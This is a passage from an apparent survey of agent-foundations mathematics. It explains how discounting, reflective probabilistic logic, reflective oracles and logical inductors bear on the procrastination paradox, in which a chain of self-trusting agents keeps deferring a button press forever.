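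### Why a best plan exists

Decision theorists would describe the same repair in terms of continuity. A utility function over endless plans is continuous if two plans that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Discounted utility has this property when the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. If two plans agree up to step M, their utilities can differ by at most the sum of the discount factors after M, which shrinks towards 0 as M grows.

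Without discounting, the utility in the button problem is not continuous. The plans "press at step 10", "press at step 100", "press at step 1,000" and so on agree with "never press" for longer and longer, but each is worth 1 and "never press" is worth 0.

If the agent has finitely many actions at each step, continuity guarantees that there is a best plan. Let V be the smallest number that no plan's value exceeds. At least one first action can be continued in ways that bring the value as close to V as we like. We choose such an action, and do the same at every later step. For any M, some plan with the same first M actions as ours has a value very close to V, and by continuity our plan's value can't be much lower. As M grows, the possible difference shrinks to 0, so our plan's value is exactly V.

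This procedure can fail in the undiscounted button problem. A value of 1 is still achievable after waiting at any given step, so no single wait is a mistake, and the procedure permits the agent to wait at every step. The resulting plan is worth 0.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this kind of failure in gambling problems in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) and separated two conditions that a good strategy must meet. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* (2023), a set of notes on optimal control, applies these conditions to problems with discounted rewards. At each step, the total is the rewards received so far plus the most the agent could still expect from its present position, discounted back to the start. The expected total begins at V and never rises.

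A strategy is thrifty if this total never falls, which means that every action keeps the best outcome within reach. It is equalizing if the part the agent has yet to collect shrinks to 0 in the long run. A strategy is optimal exactly when it is both, because its shortfall from V is the value it destroys through bad choices plus the value it keeps available but never collects. Neither loss can be negative, so the shortfall is 0 only if both are 0.

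For example, suppose a gambler starts with 1 and can repeatedly either go home or stake everything on a fair coin, which doubles the money or loses it all. Every bet has the same expected value as going home, so a gambler who always bets is thrifty, but will eventually lose everything. The strategy isn't equalizing, because the expected value still to collect stays at 1 after any number of bets, as the chance of having any money left halves with each bet while the possible fortune doubles.

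Waiting forever in the undiscounted button problem is likewise thrifty but not equalizing. An agent that checks only whether each step is acceptable tests only for thrift, so it will miss this failure. With discounting and bounded rewards, the value still to be collected is bounded and its weight shrinks to 0. Every strategy is therefore equalizing, and step-by-step checks are enough.

### Three cases with numbers

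How much discounting an agent needs depends on the problem. The figures in the following examples are illustrative arithmetic and don't come from the literature.

If the prize for pressing the button is fixed and the discount is 0.9 per step, pressing now is worth 1, pressing at the next step is worth 0.9, and pressing at the step after that is worth 0.81. Even an agent that completely trusts its successors can't justify waiting. It can argue that the next agent will either press or find something at least as good, but this only shows that waiting is worth at least 0.9.

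Discounting also supplies the base case that the original argument lacked. If everyone waits, the undiscounted problem gives only the equation EU(wait) = EU(wait), which any number satisfies. With the discount, the equation becomes EU(wait) = 0.9 × EU(wait), and the only solution is 0.

If the prize starts at 1 and grows by 20% a step, with the same discount of 0.9, each step of waiting multiplies its discounted value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Pressing the button after ten steps is worth about 2.16, and after twenty about 4.66. Whenever the agent considers pressing the button, it would do 8% better by waiting one more step, so if it always follows this reasoning, it never presses the button and gets nothing.

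The utility here is unbounded, so the argument for a best plan doesn't apply, and no best plan exists. If the prize stops growing at 100, there is a best plan. The agent should press at step 25, when the prize is about 95 and its discounted value is about 6.85. After that, the discount reduces the value faster than the remaining growth increases it.

Without discounting, a limit on the prize does not guarantee that there is a best time to press. Suppose the prize is 0 now, 1/2 at the next step, 3/4 after that, and so on, approaching 1. The agent always does slightly better by waiting, so again there is no best time. It would have to settle for a plan that is nearly best, such as pressing at step 10, which comes within 0.001 of the limit. *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a strategy to be nearly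 optimal in this sense, which Dubins and Savage had not considered.

Suppose the prize is fixed, the discount factor is 0.999 per step, and the agent estimates the value of its successor's position but may overestimate the value of waiting by 0.001. The successor's position looks the same as its own, so the agent values it at 1. One step of delay reduces this to 0.999, and the error brings it back to 1. Waiting now looks as good as pressing the button, so it passes the check. The next agent makes the same estimate and waits too. No agent ever presses the button, even though they all discount the future and no estimate is wrong by more than 0.001 about the step it covers.

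The errors add up along the line of agents. The first agent's estimate includes its own error of 0.001, plus 0.999 times the next agent's error, and so on. The total is 0.001 divided by (1 − 0.999), which is 1, the whole value of the prize. In general, an error of ε at each step can add up to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same error would add up to only 0.01, and the agent would press the button at once.

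An agent that acts only on proofs of exact comparisons makes no such errors, so any discount factor below 1 is enough for it. But an agent that uses estimates must discount at each step by more than the largest possible error in its estimates. It could instead require each successor to be more accurate, allowing errors of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on. These never add up to more than 0.002, however long the line of agents is. However, later agents would soon need more accuracy than any real estimate could achieve.

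### Does the endless case matter?

These examples are relevant to the dispute described earlier about whether the procrastination paradox is worth solving. Sceptics think it is unreasonable to demand a correct answer when an agent can wait indefinitely, while defenders reply that people see the answer immediately.

The sceptics are right about the growing prize. There is no best time to press, so an agent that fails to find one has not made a reasoning mistake, and a person would do no better. But the original button problem has an obvious best answer, which is to press now. That is worth 1, and nothing is worth more, so the lack of a correct answer can't explain why an agent would wait forever in that problem.

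The success of discounting also partly supports the sceptics. It shows that an endless future causes no problem as long as distant steps matter little, so the problem comes from giving events full weight however far away they are. An agent with a firm deadline is in the same position as one that discounts, since everything after the deadline has a weight of 0.

Even with a finite future, the agent can't use backward induction, the standard method for finite problems. This method works out the best choice at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the present. It would require the agent to work out what its successors will do in every situation they might face, which the Vingean principle rules out. The agent therefore needs a more general reason to trust its successors, and such reasons can be slightly wrong.

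The third example shows how this can lead to a bad decision in a finite world, a case some sceptics have asked for. Suppose there are only 5,000 steps and the last agent is certain to press the button. Each earlier agent overestimates the value of waiting by 0.001, as before, and so waits. By the time the last agent presses the button, the prize has lost more than 99% of its value. The recursion has a valid base case, and the loss comes from small errors that every agent passes on to the one before it.

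Defenders also object that we may not want an agent that discounts the future. Jessica Taylor, who formulated a version of the paradox for agents that use probabilities, asks whether a wonderful civilization that lasts for some finite time and then dies out could be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone with a continuous utility function has to say yes, but many people would say no. By their standards, discounting solves the problem by giving the agent the wrong goal.

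How wrong the goal is depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.999 and one decision per second, a 12-minute delay halves an event's weight. To give half weight to events 50 years away, the agent would need a factor that differs from 1 by less than half a billionth. Discounting protects an agent less the more weight it gives to the future, because an agent that relies on estimates would have to keep its error at each decision below the difference between its factor and 1, or the third example would apply to it.

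One possible defence of discounting is that it reflects risk, not indifference to the future. If there is a 0.1% chance at each step that everything ends, then an agent that cares equally about all times should still multiply the value of each later step by 0.999. This is a good reason to discount, but only at the rate of the actual risk. If civilization becomes safer over time, the risk may not add up to certain extinction. For example, if the chance of extinction is 10% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. The weight on each later step then never falls below 0.81, so an agent that wants the button pressed but doesn't care when could again leave it to its successors forever.

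## Agents that use probabilities and randomized oracles

The agents described so far act on proofs, so trusting a successor means asserting that whatever it proves is true. An agent that uses probabilities can make weaker claims about its own reasoning. If it is almost certain about what it believes, rather than completely certain, it might avoid the contradictions that come from certainty.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result along these lines by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called it a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem. Tarski had proved that a language able to express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. The new result was that such a language can describe its own probabilities, though not exactly.

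### Knowing one's own probabilities

Let P be a function that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. Christiano and his co-authors require P to be coherent, which means that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true when we pick a complete and consistent set of answers to all questions at random. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* describes how to pick such a set. We go through a list of all sentences, and whenever the answers so far leave the next sentence open, we flip a coin weighted according to P to decide whether to accept the sentence or its negation.

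Ideally, an agent with these probabilities would know exactly what they are. P(φ) would lie between a and b if and only if the agent was certain that it did. But no coherent P has this property. Let S be the sentence "P(S) is less than 1". If P(S) is less than 1, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain of S and P(S) is 1. If P(S) is 1, the agent is certain that P(S) is less than 1, so P(S) is less than 1.

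Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only half of the requirement, for all rational numbers a and b:

*If a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".*

With this reflection principle, the agent knows each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but may not know the exact value.

To see how this helps, let G be the sentence "You give me a probability below 30%."

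- If the agent gives G less than 30%, it is certain that it does. That is what G says, so the agent gives G 100%, a contradiction.
- If it gives G more than 30%, it is certain of that too. It is then certain that G is false and gives it 0%, also a contradiction.
- So it gives G exactly 30%.

An agent with exact self-knowledge would contradict itself after giving G 30%, because it would know that 30% is not below 30% and would therefore give G 0%. But the reflection principle only makes the agent certain that G's probability is between, say, 29.999% and 30.001%. The agent gives a 30% chance to that probability being slightly below 30%, and a 70% chance to its being exactly 30% or slightly above. This is consistent with giving G 30%, because G is true exactly when its probability is below 30%.

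### Why such probabilities exist

We can draw a graph for G whose horizontal axis is a guess x for the probability of G. The vertical axis shows the probabilities that an agent could give G if it knew x to within any margin of error, however small. When x is below 0.3, the agent is certain that G is true, so the height is 1. When x is above 0.3, the height is 0. When x is exactly 0.3, the agent can't tell whether G is true, so every height from 0 to 1 is allowed.

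The graph runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3, and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal, where the guess equals the probability the agent gives. If the agent knew x exactly, the only height allowed at 0.3 would be 0, and the graph would jump over the diagonal without touching it.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this idea to all sentences at once. For each guess P′, consider the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P′(φ) is between a and b". This set is never empty, it contains every mixture of its members, and the graph matching each P′ to its set is closed. The theorem then guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, so P assigns probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself. Mathematicians use the same kind of theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria, in which each player's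 strategy is a best response to the others'.

This proof shows that a suitable P exists, but not how to calculate it or how an agent should use it to make decisions. The obvious rule, to take the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it, can fail when the agent is certain that it won't take some action, because the probabilities conditional on that action can then be almost anything. An agent might choose 5 dollars over 10 because it believes that it would get nothing if it took the 10. Readers of the draft soon ran into problems like this, which the reflection principle is too weak to rule out.

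The agent can't believe that it obeys the reflection principle, either. Let S be the sentence "P(S) is less than 1". By the reflection principle, P(S) can't be less than 1, so it is 1. Let R be the statement that P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. The agent can repeat our argument and conclude that if R is true, then P(S) is 1 and S is false. So it must give "S is false" at least as much probability as R. But it gives S probability 1, so it must give R probability 0.

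The agent is therefore certain that R is false, although R is true. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a similar result. It came out of an attempt to build a system that gave its own reflection principle a small probability and then became more confident by repeatedly conditioning on it. This can't work if the starting probability is 0.

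So the agent is right about each of its probabilities to within any margin, but it can't believe that this holds for all of them. The theory T in the first section had a similar limitation with its own proofs. To approve a successor in advance, the agent again needs the general statement.

### The button problem with probabilities

An agent with these probabilities also procrastinates, and the paradox is almost unchanged. Fallenstein showed this in a brief 2014 technical report, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic".

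We can derive a version of it from the reflection principle. As before, G(n) is the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n waits if P(G(n)) is 1 and presses otherwise. Suppose P(G(n)) is less than 1 for some n.

1. If some agent after agent n+1 presses, then some agent after agent n presses. So P(G(n+1)) is no higher than P(G(n)), and is also less than 1.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement "P(G(n+1)) is less than 1".
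3. By the agents' rule, this statement means that agent n+1 presses. So P gives probability 1 to agent n+1 pressing.
4. Agent n+1 comes after agent n, so P(G(n)) is 1. This contradicts the assumption.

So P(G(n)) is 1 for every n. Every agent waits, certain that a later one will press the button, and nobody ever presses it.

The agents can all be wrong without contradicting themselves because they don't know their probabilities exactly. Each agent gives G(n) a probability of exactly 1, but knows only that this probability is within any margin of 1. As far as it can tell, some later agent will be infinitesimally short of certainty and so will press the button. The small error that made the reflection principle consistent also allows the agents' false belief.

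Requiring less confidence doesn't help. If each agent waits whenever P(G(n)) is at least 99%, the same four steps show that P(G(n)) is at least 99% for every n, so again nobody presses.

A reader of the post on the reflection principle wondered whether allowing a fixed margin of error might block Fallenstein's proof. Someone replied that the original principle already implies a version with such a margin for one sentence at a time. They also recalled a proof by Christiano that a version for all sentences at once is impossible if the margin is small enough, but could not remember the details.

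### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a related tool, the reflective oracle, in 2015, partly as a foundation for game theory. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult that same oracle.

Each question names a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, require the oracle to follow two rules:

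- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

In all other cases the oracle can give either answer or choose between them at random. These cases occur when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and can also occur when M might run forever without output.

Suppose M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if it answers "no" 30% of the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the rules then allow either answer. No other probability works. If the oracle answered "no" more than 30% of the time, M would output 1 with probability greater than 0.3, and the rules would require the oracle always to answer "yes". If it answered "no"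 less than 30% of the time, the rules would require it always to answer "no".

This resembles matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, but if both players choose at random, neither can do better by changing strategy.

### Taylor's machines

Taylor used reflective oracles to give a simpler version of the probabilistic paradox. For each agent i, a machine A_i outputs 1 if agent i presses the button, and a machine B_i is meant to output 1 if agent i or any later agent presses it.

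Agent i asks the oracle to compare the probability that B_{i+1} outputs 1 with the threshold 1. If the probability is less than 1, the oracle must answer no, and the agent presses the button. If the probability is exactly 1, the oracle can give either answer, and the agent presses only if the answer is no. This rule seems reasonable, because pressing the button can't improve the outcome if someone is certain to press it later.

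B_i should output 1 if either A_i or B_{i+1} does. But if B_i ran B_{i+1}, which ran B_{i+2}, and so on, the computation might never end. Taylor avoids this by having B_i query the oracle for the probability that A_i or B_{i+1} outputs 1, and then output 1 with that probability.

It does this one binary digit at a time. It first checks whether the probability is greater than 1/2, which gives the first digit, and then flips a coin. On heads, it outputs that digit. On tails, it finds the next digit by comparing the probability with 3/4 if the first digit was 1, or 1/4 if it was 0, and flips again. It continues this way until a flip comes up heads. It outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, matching the digits' place values in binary. The chance of outputting 1 is therefore exactly the required probability, and the procedure takes two coin flips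 on average.

Write b_i for the probability that B_i outputs 1, and suppose that some b_i is less than 1.

1. B_i outputs 1 at least as often as B_{i+1} does, so b_{i+1} is also less than 1.
2. The oracle therefore has to tell agent i that b_{i+1} is below the threshold, and agent i presses the button.
3. If agent i is certain to press, b_i is 1, which contradicts the assumption.

So every reflective oracle gives every B_i probability 1. But every agent's question is then exactly at the threshold, where the oracle can give either answer. It can always answer no, so that every agent presses, or always answer yes, so that none does. Both are consistent, because b_i is 1 whenever b_{i+1} is 1, whatever agent i does.

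If agents had no rule for pressing, any value of b_i would be consistent as long as it was the same for every i. But each agent presses if b_{i+1} is below 1, which rules out every value except 1, so no agent has to press.

The oracle is right about these machines, because each B_i does output 1 with probability 1. But if nobody presses the button, B_i outputs 1 only because the oracle reports that B_{i+1} will, and this output is unrelated to the button. An agent can therefore have accurate beliefs about B_i and still be wrong about what B_i was supposed to represent.

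Taylor notes that the proof for Christiano's logic is similar, except that it doesn't define later presses by recursion the way the B machines do. She hoped a solution for the simpler oracle case might carry over to the logic.

### Adding a discount

Fallenstein suggested requiring continuous utility, which discounting provides, and then proving that agents with reflective oracles choose optimally.

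Suppose that in Taylor's machines, after a decision to wait, there is a 10% chance that the next machine outputs 0 and stops, and otherwise the calculation continues with the next agent, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is now worth at most 0.9, and pressing is worth 1. The comparison is no longer at the threshold, so the oracle has to give a definite answer, and the agent presses the button.

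Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove a much more general result. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each step has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that the discount factors are computable and have a finite sum. The environment can be anything that a coin-flipping program with access to the oracle could simulate, including other agents that use the same oracle. They show that every such environment has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can carry out.

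The proof has two parts. First, a program with the oracle can estimate the value of the agent's position from finite plans plus a limit on what later steps could add, as in the discounted comparisons of the previous section. Second, suppose the agent has two actions, α and β, with values V(α) and V(β). One can construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + V(α) − V(β)) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. The oracle can randomize only when the two actions are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent takes.

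Taylor's agents also let the oracle break ties, with much worse results. They valued waiting and pressing equally because b_{i+1} was 1, but that value came only from an endless series of other machines. With discounting, the agent compares rewards it can obtain, so a tie is harmless.

These agents also avoid a drawback of the proof-based approach in the previous section, where an agent on a chain of theories had to use a different theory after every rewrite. Here the agent consults the same oracle at every step. Its policy is optimal after every possible history, so it is correct to assume when planning that its later choices will be good. However, nobody can build the oracle that the agent relies on.

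### In what sense the oracle is computable

The original proof that reflective oracles exist was not constructive. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that at least one is limit computable. This means a program can produce, for each of the oracle's answer probabilities, an endless series of guesses that converges to the correct value. But the program's output doesn't indicate when a guess is close enough.

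The program works by trial and error. It lists all possible questions and assigns answer probabilities to the first few, using only a small set of round numbers. It then runs the machines in these questions for a limited number of steps and checks whether any answer already breaks the rules. If none does, it adds another question, uses a finer set of numbers and runs the machines for longer. If no acceptable extension exists, it goes back and changes an earlier answer.

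Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program can go back to it only finitely often. Since a reflective oracle exists, some series of choices never fails. Each part of the answer therefore eventually stops changing, and in the limit the program produces a reflective oracle.

This is possible even though the oracle answers questions about what programs will output, which looks harder than deciding whether they halt, a problem whose answer no program can approximate with a known error. The oracle can give any answer about a program that never outputs anything, so its answers don't reveal which programs halt. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide in general whether programs halt.

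No reflective oracle is computable in the ordinary sense, though, and convergence in the limit is a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act. If the agent stops the program after an hour, it doesn't know whether the current guess is close to the truth or the program would have replaced it a minute later.

### Reasoning about equally capable agents

The 2016 paper's main aim was to solve the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game will learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to its beliefs and those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give some positive probability to what the other players actually do.

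Large sets of strategies with this property are hard to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we can start with the set of strategies that cooperate until some chosen step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

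An agent that reasons about every strategy in a set usually has to be more powerful than all of them, so it can't consider agents like itself. This resembles the ladder of theories, on which a parent could approve only successors weaker than itself. Reflective oracles let an agent reason about agents as powerful as itself. The set of strategies that a program with such an oracle can carry out contains all computable strategies and the best responses to suitable beliefs about the whole set.

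Even so, an agent can give the truth some probability and still make bad decisions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Each agent starts out almost certain that if it departs from a particular routine, it will never get a reward again. One agent always plays the same side, and the other repeats a fixed pattern. Both give some probability to the truth, which is that a change would be safe, but they get enough reward from their routines that changing doesn't seem worth the risk, so they never find out.

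The paper's solution is Thompson sampling. An agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1. They may still respond badly in situations that never come up, because they cannot learn about those.

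Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, correct and extend these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They concede that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Its convergence result needed Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer considered players who choose the best action according to their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such players converge to approximate equilibrium in a known repeated game.

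They also extend reflective oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs. The oracle's answers must correspond to probabilities that add up to 1 across all the outputs, even for a machine that may never halt. Some of these oracles are also limit-computable. The new results, like the old ones, assume that the discounted rewards have a finite sum, so they don't apply to the original button problem.

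Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to construct an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. A computable agent can't in general predict itself by running its own program, because the program would have to run itself again, and so on without end. The oracle avoids this regress and gives the agent consistent beliefs about its own policy.

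## Logical inductors, which learn to trust their later beliefs

A reflective oracle gives an agent accurate beliefs about reasoners as powerful as itself, but nobody can build one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that an ordinary computer could run, given enough time. The algorithm assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it runs for longer. Some of the statements are about its own future probabilities, which it learns to trust in the long run.

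Logical inductors deal with uncertainty about logic. Someone can know which program computes the digits of π without knowing whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

### A market in mathematical statements

On each day n, the algorithm publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a 75% probability. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences, and simple programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices.

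Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover reaches this sentence on day 100, the trader has spent 50 dollars by then, which is the most it could have lost. From then on, every share is certain to pay 1 dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. Only raising the price can stop these gains.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the results proven so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings under these assignments never falls below some fixed floor but can rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power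 of n. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

Prices in such a market must reflect patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes extremely long to run, and nobody can prove the general rule. For each n, let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program on input n proves φₙ. If the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the profit and start again. So Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1, even if the proof of φₙ arrives millions of days later. The same holds for any list of provable sentences that a program can write down quickly. If the sentences on such a list are refutable instead, the price approaches 0.

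The algorithm finds its prices by simulating the traders. On day n, it combines a growing number of them into one large trader, giving each a budget and a fixed weight, then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains add up to at most 1 dollar in total. This means no single trader can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. If one could, the combined trader would also make unlimited profits, because it always holds a fixed fraction of that trader's shares and the budgets limit what the others can lose.

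Suitable prices exist because traders must respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price makes only a small change in what they buy. Without this rule, the 30% sentence from the previous section would have no stable price, since a trader could buy it at any price below 30 cents and sell it at 30 cents or more. With the rule, the traders stop trading at some price very close to 30 cents.

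### Trusting a theory for any finite time

A logical inductor for PA, meaning one whose theorem prover works from the axioms of PA, comes to trust PA, even though PA cannot prove its own consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The inductor can also learn to trust a stronger theory such as ZFC to the same extent, if that theory is consistent.

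This would help with the register problem from the second section, where a parent could not rule out that its theory proved a wrong answer to a multiplication. An inductor becomes almost certain that no such proof exists within any computable search limit.

A logical inductor never becomes certain of the unqualified statement that PA is consistent. Its price for that statement converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the theorem prover never rules out the nonstandard models in which some infinite number encodes a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable for a computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit. No such method can become certain of every true statement of the form "this never happens" just by checking more and more cases.

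### The self-trust theorem

To state what an inductor believes about its later beliefs, we have to say which later day we mean. A deferral function f assigns a later day f(n) to each day n, for example n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ. The inductor must be able to work out the date in a reasonable time by the time it arrives. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, gives the idea informally as

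Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

In words, the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p. For example, it may give φ a low probability today, but conditional on its giving φ a probability above 95% on day f(n), its probability for φ today is at least about 95%.

If the inductor didn't trust itself in this way, a trader could profit. Suppose the inductor sells a bet on φ for 60 cents, with a refund if the price of φ on day f(n) is not above 95 cents. The trader buys the bet. If the price is not above 95 cents that day, the trader gets its money back. If it is, the trader sells its share in φ and gains at least 35 cents, whether or not φ is true. The trader needs to know the date in advance so that it can close each bet before making too many others.

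The informal version is false for some sentences. Let φ be "on day f(n), my price will be below 50 cents." If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so on that supposition the inductor should give φ a probability of 0, not 50%. The actual theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later price is at most p, and rises gradually to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, where δ is a small margin. Write 1(φ) for the number that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n. The self-trust theorem says that

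Eₙ(1(φ) × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w).

The sentence φ, the number p and the margin δ may change with n if each follows a suitably computable pattern. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right side by at most an amount that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

For the troublesome sentence, the weight is positive only when φ is false, so the left side is 0. By the theorem, Eₙ(w) must then approach 0 too, so the inductor must expect that its later price won't be noticeably above 50 cents. This expectation is correct, because the price settles extremely close to 50 cents.

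The guarantee is weak when the inductor thinks it is unlikely to become confident later. Suppose p is 0.95 and the remaining error is 0.01. If Eₙ(w) is 0.2, the present belief in φ, given later confidence, is at least 0.95 − 0.01/0.2 = 0.90. If Eₙ(w) is only 0.01, the lower limit is −0.05, which is no constraint because a probability cannot be negative. An agent may therefore have little reason to trust its later self in cases where its later confidence would surprise it.

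### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from being certain of the whole reflection schema for its own theory. A logical inductor doesn't have this certainty. For example, it never becomes sure that the theory is consistent, which the schema implies.

A logical inductor trusts its own price on a particular later day. It treats that price as an estimate that may be wrong, and the trust holds only approximately and in the long run. Löb's proof requires the theory itself to prove an exact implication from "provable" to "true", and the self-trust theorem doesn't provide one.

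*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the 2016 criterion alongside Löb's theorem as a way to get more than a yes-or-no answer. An agent that searches for proofs up to some length either finds one or doesn't, but an agent dealing with an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about what the program will do before it has found any proof.

A suggester-verifier agent trusts a conclusion because it has a proof, while an inductor relies on what has worked so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) similarly contrasts inductors with its own approach, which tries to estimate mathematical quantities from explicit arguments.

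Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had a proof. An inductor can learn to trust another reasoner's theorems in the same way, even if that reasoner is not a copy of itself. But the other reasoner has to produce its claims quickly enough for the traders to use them. The inductor also needs a record of the reasoner's past claims, and an agent deciding whether to build a successor doesn't have one yet.

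### No guarantee on any given day

All these results describe what happens as n grows. We could replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite loss. An agent that must approve a particular successor today therefore can't use the theorem to show that its present beliefs are any good.

Nobody can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence had a proof. We could then search for a proof of φ while also searching for a margin that φ's price falls outside after the computed day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence without a proof has a limit below 1. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no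 program can do.

The algorithm also takes an extreme amount of computation, because it simulates more and more traders and finds its prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime" and offer the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, not a practical tool. A comment on *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post about agents that predict themselves, explains why self-prediction requires so much computation. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for t steps needs roughly 2ˡ × t steps, so a hypothesis about the agent has to predict a computation far larger than any it could run. Similarly, the traders can learn patterns in the inductor's later prices but can't calculate those prices in advance.

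### The button problem again

The self-trust theorem is about beliefs, so to see whether an inductor procrastinates we need a rule for acting. Let G(n) again be the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button", where agent n is the agent on day n. Agent n waits if Pₙ(G(n)) is at least 0.99, and presses otherwise. Each agent follows this rule, even if an earlier agent has already pressed.

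Suppose the agent presses on infinitely many days. Then every G(n) is true, and running the calculation up to the next press proves it. A program can quickly list the sentences G(1), G(2), G(3), ..., so Pₙ(G(n)) approaches 1. From some day on, this probability stays above 0.99 and the agent always waits, which contradicts the supposition. The agent therefore presses on only finitely many days.

After the last of these days, the agent waits forever, and every day it is at least 99% sure that it will press later. It may press a few times early on, while its beliefs are still poor, but if the button first becomes available after the last press, the agent never presses it. **Logical inductors can therefore procrastinate forever**, and better beliefs make this more likely, because the agent presses only before it has learned the pattern.

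Self-trust doesn't prevent this, because each day's belief agrees with the later ones and all of them are wrong. The traders can't correct the price either. G(n) is false, but the theorem prover never refutes it, so a trader that keeps selling shares in it at 99 cents can never rule out having to pay 1 dollar for each, and its possible losses grow without limit.

The same inductor gives almost no probability to a press by any particular date. The statement "someone presses after day n but no later than day 2n" is false for every n after the last press, and a calculation refutes it, so the probability the inductor gives it on day n approaches 0. Like the theory W in the first section, the inductor predicts that something will happen at some time while ruling out each particular time.

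A deadline fixed in advance prevents the endless delay. Suppose a new task arrives each day, and the task from day n is due by day f(n). The agent puts off a task only if it is at least 99% sure that it will do the task on a later day, by the deadline. On the day of the deadline, no such day remains. Once the inductor has learned this trivial fact, the agent does the task, so it misses at most finitely many deadlines. It may still leave each task until the last day, like the agents on the ladder of theories.

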